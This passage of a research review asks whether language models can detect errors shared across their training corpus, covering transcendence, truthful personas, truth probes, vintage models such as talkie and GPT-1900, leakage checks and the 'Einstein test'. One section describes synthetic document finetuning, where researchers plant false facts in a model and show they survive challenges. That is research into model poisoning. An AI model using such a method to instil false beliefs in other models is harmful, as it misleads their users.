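More encouragingly, Krestnikov found that models preferred correct solutions more often when a corpus with a consistent false rule also included tasks linking its problems to checks in other areas of mathematics. The smallest model's preference for the correct solution rose from 47% to 71% of pairs, and the 86-million-parameter model's rose from 51% to 61%. As with the two boards whose separate lengths contradicted their combined length, a false rule is harder to maintain when its results have to fit with something else. But Krestnikov measured this effect only by comparing pairs of solutions, the method that exaggerated the other effects, so the true preference may be smaller.

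### Models that outperform their sources

The way a model chooses its answers can also remove errors. At a temperature setting near zero, a model almost always picks the most probable word. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models answered this way, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained on a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Random errors divide their half of the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can rank first even if it is no more probable than the wrong ones combined.

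Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They trained models with 50 million parameters on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

Suppose five players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes. A model that plays each move as often as they do will also play the best one 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that copies players this way can never beat the best of them on average. But a model that always plays the most common move will play the best one every time, as long as no single mistake is as common.

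Sampling at a low temperature amplifies shared errors, as any majority vote does. If the players all make the same mistake 60% of the time, the model will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and they suspect this is because stronger players' moves are less varied.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the experiment with facts about invented people and places. They simulated 100 sources, each of which knew only 20% of the facts and made its own mistakes about the rest. At zero temperature, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly.

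Mistakes on real questions are often much less varied. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, but propose that a model can still learn the truth if experts write more about what they know. In their simulations, a model could be nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1% of the facts, if there were enough sources and they mostly wrote about their specialities. However, the simulated sources seem to have made their mistakes independently, so the simulations do not directly test the effect of shared misconceptions.

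If 5% of writers know the truth and everyone else repeats the same mistake, the proposal requires the experts to write more than 19 times as much per person for the truth to be more common. If only one writer in a thousand knows it, that writer must produce more than 999 times as much as each of the others. The proposal does not help with an error that nearly all sources share, including the experts.

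Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine facts when no single source had all of them. For example, one source might give a person's birthplace and another might say who governs that place. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. This ability could be more useful than voting against a shared error, because a model could use it to derive a consequence that contradicts the error. But the model would have to be given the right question or generate it itself.

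### Truthful personas

A model might also learn which sources are truthful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can lower its training loss by recognising this group, called a truthful persona, and predicting text to match. It could then give truthful answers on subjects where most of the corpus is wrong.

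Their main evidence came from Alpaca, a small model of that period. They trained it further on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, then tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated judge's figure to 10%. The training could not have taught Alpaca the answers to the test questions, so it seems to have changed which kind of source the model imitated.

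A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can do better by learning to answer no. On a separate set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still lowered the score to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on invented arithmetic, where each simulated source used either the true or the false meaning of each operation. When some sources were truthful about everything, a model gave true answers for a truthful source even on an operation it had never seen that source use. When the sources were truthful about different operations, with no consistently truthful group, the model gave false answers even for the most truthful source, although every true meaning was in the training data.

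Whether adopting a persona reduces a shared error depends on which sources share it. Suppose careful sources write 30% of the passages on some question and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 20% of the time. Only 41% of the passages are right, but a model that imitates the careful sources will be right 90% of the time. If the careful sources had all relied on the same faulty survey and were right only 5% of the time, a model that imitated them would do worse than one that imitated the other sources. Joshi and colleagues say that, on their hypothesis, models could not generalise truthfully to a context where the training data contains no true statements.

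### Truth encodings

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a related explanation that doesn't depend on differences in style. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than other pages to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore better predict the rest.

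The evidence offered that false statements cluster comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The bomb did not explode", the explosion would be labelled false even if the article was right.

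Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. Both facts were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. The model memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500, its internal activity began to separate true sequences from false ones, and it became less confident about the second fact when the first was wrong. This separation also appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were correct, but not when all of them were.

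The behaviour of Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, is consistent with this. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a third less than a quarter as much probability as it did after true ones. Shifting its internal activity by the difference between its activity on true and false statements made the correct ending more probable again.

In this account, however, the "true" answer is the most frequent one in training. If 95% of passages gave the same wrong height for a mountain, the model would encode that height as true. The few correct passages would look like errors, and the model would become less confident about the facts that came after them. So the mechanism that helps a model discount unreliable text could also make it discount a correct source that nearly all others contradict.

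Probes that read truth from a model's activity, including those based on consistency, have the same limitation and can also detect properties other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes of a model's early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, but it also found that a probe for what people of a past era believed was almost unrelated to its truth probe. So a model can apparently represent a belief as popular without representing it as true, at least when later text has corrected the belief. Researchers can run a more controlled test by planting false facts in a trained model.

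### What sounds true

Even when a corpus contains the correction, training does not steadily move a model towards it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of two families of open models saved at different points in training. They showed each version some obviously true and obviously false claims, correctly labelled, then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model should do well on this second set if it has learned to recognise what is true, and badly if it has learned what sounds true.

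The models switched repeatedly between the two. On a similar test, which required calculating an answer instead of continuing an obvious sequence, a 32-billion-parameter model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% while training on about 40 billion more tokens (words or parts of words). Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of answering compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the text it was recently trained on may determine which one it uses. Larger models did better, but switched in the same way on harder tasks.

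These models could switch back to the truth about Mercury because their corpora contained it. When no text corrects an error, what sounds true is the same as what the corpus supports, so recovering from such a lapse would not remove the error.

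## Do models notice planted errors, or errors that history later corrected?

If a model reports no errors in its corpus, there may be none, or it may have missed them all. To find out which, testers need to know of an error in the corpus that nobody has pointed out to the model. They can't use a misconception they share, but they can plant a false claim in the model's training text. They can also build a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date, and use later knowledge to identify what that text got wrong.

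Both kinds of trial need true claims for comparison. Suppose a model checks 100 claims, 20 of them false, and flags 15 of the false ones and 40 of the true ones. It has caught three quarters of the errors, but only 27% of its flags are right, compared with 20% if it flagged claims at random.

### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in language models, usually one at a time. Each false fact began as a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, with supporting evidence and likely consequences. A language model turned the description into thousands of news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already finished its ordinary training, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 normal web pages. This is called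 synthetic document finetuning.

The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the model had already read |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
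| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Science that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

A model could learn to recite a sentence without using it anywhere else, so the tests included tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Except for the egregious falsehoods, the models mostly acted on what they had learned from the planted documents. The false law of gravity even affected their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

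Slocum and colleagues then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the planted facts only slightly. They also asked the models to find the mistake in a passage that repeated the planted claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The models stuck to most of the claims, apart from some of the egregious ones, and often argued back with details from the planted documents.

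Models that had only read a false claim in their instructions were asked the same questions. They used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The tests can therefore detect a shallow belief, which makes it more significant that the planted beliefs passed.

Thinking for longer made little difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, for up to a simulated working day of thought and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. None of their methods consistently weakened the planted beliefs, although the model's actual reasoning became repetitive after about 1,200 tokens. In one answer, it recalled that the common advice for cakes was 350 °F and still settled on 450 °F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning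 gives models no incentive to criticise their firmest beliefs. Newer models may do better, but size alone may not help, because the planting worked better on larger models in these experiments.

Whether a model appears to notice an error can depend on how it is asked. The model with the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A developer who had tested it only on physics problems would have concluded that it couldn't detect the error.

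### Claims that clash with the rest of the corpus

Many other facts in a corpus depend on the law of gravity. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 5.2² = 27 Earth years. Under the true law it lasts 5.2^1.5 = 11.9 Earth years, which matches the figure in astronomy books. Far fewer facts depend on Indonesia's application to join BRICS, and nothing the model had read before the planted documents could contradict the false report.

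Signals inside the models showed a similar pattern. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted claims as true and the correct alternatives as false, except for the egregious falsehoods. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained each probe to separate true from false on all subjects but one, then tested it on the remaining subject. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

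Even where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages did, and one probe partly responded to how normal a statement seemed. A mistake that thousands of people had written down in the ordinary way would lack these cues.

These experiments only partly match a corpus-wide bias. For three of the four kinds of claim, the models had already trained on correct text, whereas a corpus-wide bias leaves little or no correct text to learn from. The planted documents also came at the end of training and made up half of the text at that stage, which may have given them more influence than the same number of documents scattered through a normal corpus.

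Claims about events after the model's text ends avoid the first problem, and they were also the hardest to detect. But most are isolated news items. A long-standing scientific error, such as Millikan's value for the viscosity of air, affects many calculations, so a model would have more chances to catch it. But people who share an error for decades may adjust their other beliefs to fit it. Slocum and colleagues tested single facts, so their results don't show what would happen with a larger system of connected beliefs.

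### Models that stop before 1931

Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, come closer to the real problem, because a corpus that ends in 1900 contains none of the corrections published in 1905. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents, court cases and other text from before 1931, a cutoff chosen because of American copyright law. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens, mostly from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900.

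Luo and colleagues gave these models and a small modern one the same multiple-choice science questions. The questions come from school tests and mostly have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions right (%) | Harder questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
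| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Some of the questions may be about things people didn't know in 1900. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions would probably fail to discover relativity, whatever its corpus contained.

Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation, to separate the effect of the old text from the effect of the model's size. Talkie does worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The researchers suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. The twin could also serve as a control in tests of discovery. If it can't use relativity to solve a problem after reading about relativity, then talkie's failure to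 invent relativity is weak evidence about what the text of 1930 could support.

Vintage models may also recognise more than they can express. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on old text did best when the test measured the probability they gave to a suitable answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. So a tester might learn more by giving a vintage model several explanations of an experiment and comparing their probabilities than by asking it to write an essay. The explanations would have to match in style and length, since either can make an explanation more probable.

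### Text from the future

A vintage model's success is hard to interpret if later text has leaked into its corpus. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but the same article shows talkie naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing some of his laws, with several details wrong. Later text can enter a corpus because libraries misdate books and modern editions of old works add introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their corpus, but acknowledge that removing all later text is still difficult.

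Post-training can also introduce later knowledge, because the example answers usually come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an answer for TypewriterLM only if each of its words came from a particular passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

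GPT-1900 was less protected from modern knowledge. 网易's *Nature：AI重生到1900，这一世抢先爱因斯坦提出光量子* (2026) reports that Hla used Claude models to write practice questions and answers, and modern models to grade GPT-1900 during reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly graded answers more likely. A grader that knows modern physics might give higher marks to answers that resemble it, which could steer the model towards the right theory even if the model never read any modern physics. Hla acknowledged that using modern models made it hard to call the experiment uncontaminated.

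Researchers check for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole description. On nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* history feature, talkie's surprise was higher for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found similar increases after the vintage models' cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed comparatively flat. These later events act as negative controls, since a clean model's training data should contain nothing about them. But an average over thousands of events would hardly change if the training data included a few pages about relativity by mistake.

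Even a few leaked pages could account for an apparent discovery. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a corpus contains a leaked explanation of some discovery. A model that has read the explanation would reproduce the idea half the time, and a model that has not would find it 1% of the time. If the model succeeds, the probability of a leak rises from 10% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. The less likely we think a real discovery is, the more confident we need to be that the corpus has no leaks before we credit the model with one.

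Another approach is to use a strong modern model and disguise the question. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical terms, then asks models to solve them. This avoids the weakness of vintage models, but a model could still recognise a famous discovery from the puzzle's structure.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *Nature* discussed attempts at such an "Einstein test" that September. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises the *Nature* article for China's *Science and Technology Daily* and reports that AI is still far from passing.

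Hla tried to get GPT-1900 to rediscover the light quantum, special relativity and general relativity. The model was trained on general books and newspapers, plus more than 2,600 older works on physics and other sciences. Hla had deleted every document that mentioned Einstein, quantum mechanics or relativity.

The light quantum explains the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light delivered its energy as a continuous wave, we would expect brighter light to give each electron more energy. Instead, brighter light frees more electrons, and light of a higher frequency gives each one more energy. Below a certain frequency, no electrons come out however bright the light is. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers its energy in separate portions of size

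E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is the Planck constant. If freeing an electron takes energy W, the electron can have at most hν − W left over. In sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A portion of red light carries about 1.8, which is too little to free an electron, but a portion of violet light carries about 3.1 and leaves up to 0.8.

Hla's prompt listed the observations and the classical assumptions that conflict with them. GPT-1900 had to say which assumption was wrong and suggest an explanation. In one answer, it proposed that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses. Hla called this a flash of intuition but said the model was far from rediscovering the light quantum.

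There are other explanations for the answer. The model's corpus included *Opticks*, in which Isaac Newton suggested that light consists of small bodies, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. The reported answer also omits the link between a pulse's energy and its frequency that explains why dim violet light succeeds where bright red light fails. The answer could also be luck. If each answer has a 1% chance of resembling the right idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 answers will.

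Much of the reasoning was also already in the prompt, which gave GPT-1900 evidence from after its cutoff, arranged to show where the old theory failed. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light does not give electrons more energy, and Millikan confirmed the exact relationship between the electrons' energy and the light's frequency only in the 1910s. For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift, who can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. Even with this help, the model failed most of the physics tasks, often producing sentences that sounded like the physics of the time but did not fit together.

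The photoelectric problem would be a fairer test with a later cutoff, because Einstein had read Max Planck's 1900 work on portions of energy. In *GPT-1905*, mhla describes a companion model that has read Planck's early work but nothing about special relativity or the photon. But it is the same size as GPT-1900, so a failure would be just as hard to interpret.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a kind of reasoning that discoveries like general relativity require. If so, a larger vintage model would also fail. The paper uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which the cold bias in old ocean records can illustrate. Deduction applies a rule (water cools in a canvas bucket) to a case (these sailors used canvas buckets) to predict a result (their readings are too low). Induction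 infers the rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as an unusually cold ocean, and proposes a case or a new rule that would explain it.

Zahavy thinks that language models are very good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but that neither kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to predict, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost none. The one known exception was that Mercury's orbit turned 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicted, which is less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury travels around the Sun in that time. Replacing Newton's theory would therefore have reduced a model's prediction errors very little, and adding an unseen planet might have been a simpler fix. Deduction only draws conclusions from existing premises, so it could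 not have supplied the new ones. In Zahavy's account, Einstein found them by imagining physical situations such as falling, and a model would need a simulated physical world to do the same.

Some experimental evidence supports this. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it had apparently learned a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. The result shows that good predictions don't guarantee a correct general law. Because this was a specialised model trained on orbits, the result doesn't show that a language model with a physics library couldn't find one.

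The best reply is that a model need not make the leap in one step. It can propose many premises, work out their consequences and discard the ones that fail. Einstein also spent years on equations he later abandoned. Zahavy accepts that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity, and that Einstein's final equations could be checked against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had published the 43 seconds of arc long before 1911, so a vintage model could make that check using only its corpus.

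Mathematics gives some support to this reply. In May 2026, AI refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. According to 张, Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. Mathematicians can use deduction to confirm that a refutation works, but not to work out which construction to try. Mullainathan adds that the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, published the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) likewise wrote that most systems were reusing published techniques, while calling their progress astoundingly fast.

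Zahavy could answer that the AI refuted the conjecture without changing the axioms of mathematics, whereas Einstein changed the premises of physics. That difference is real, but it doesn't come close to showing that language models are "structurally incapable" of changing premises. GPT-1900's failures can't show this either, because a model of that size struggles with school science.

### Noticing an error without explaining it

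Zahavy thinks an AI that searched pre-Einstein physics literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have noticed that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, but adds that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix". Identifying the error matters more for detecting a corpus-wide bias. A model that did only that would still have given its developers a reason to distrust absolute time, which almost every physics book of 1900 took for granted.

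Correcting a bias is also often easier than developing relativity. To explain the cold ocean records, climate scientists had to choose the right cause, but they didn't need a new theory of heat. Most biases in measurements and surveys can probably also be explained without a new theory.

Conflicts that look alike can need different fixes. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune. They later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but never found the proposed planet, Vulcan. In both cases a planet was slightly out of its predicted position, but the first conflict arose from an incomplete list of planets and the second from an incomplete theory of gravity.

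Sometimes both sides of a conflict are wrong. In 1897 Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, while many geologists thought its rocks had taken about 100 million years to form. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion. A model with text up to 1900 could notice the disagreement and even find a good criticism of Kelvin's method. John Perry had pointed out in 1895 that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its interior. But if the model then sided with the geologists, its estimate would still be about 45 times too small.

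An Einstein test could therefore score noticing a conflict separately from explaining it. A tester would give a vintage model claims that were accepted in its period, some of which were later overturned, and ask which ones conflict with other evidence in its corpus. The tester would ask for an explanation only after the model had answered. In current scientific work, people often still notice the problem themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result from February 2026 in which people identified the problem and a model simplified and generalised the formulas.

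Models with different cutoffs could show how much contrary evidence a corpus needs before a model notices an error. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, so these models learned from text in which the majority was wrong. A tester could ask each model to weigh Wegener's evidence, such as matching fossils and coastlines on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and see whether the later models are more willing to disagree with the majority.
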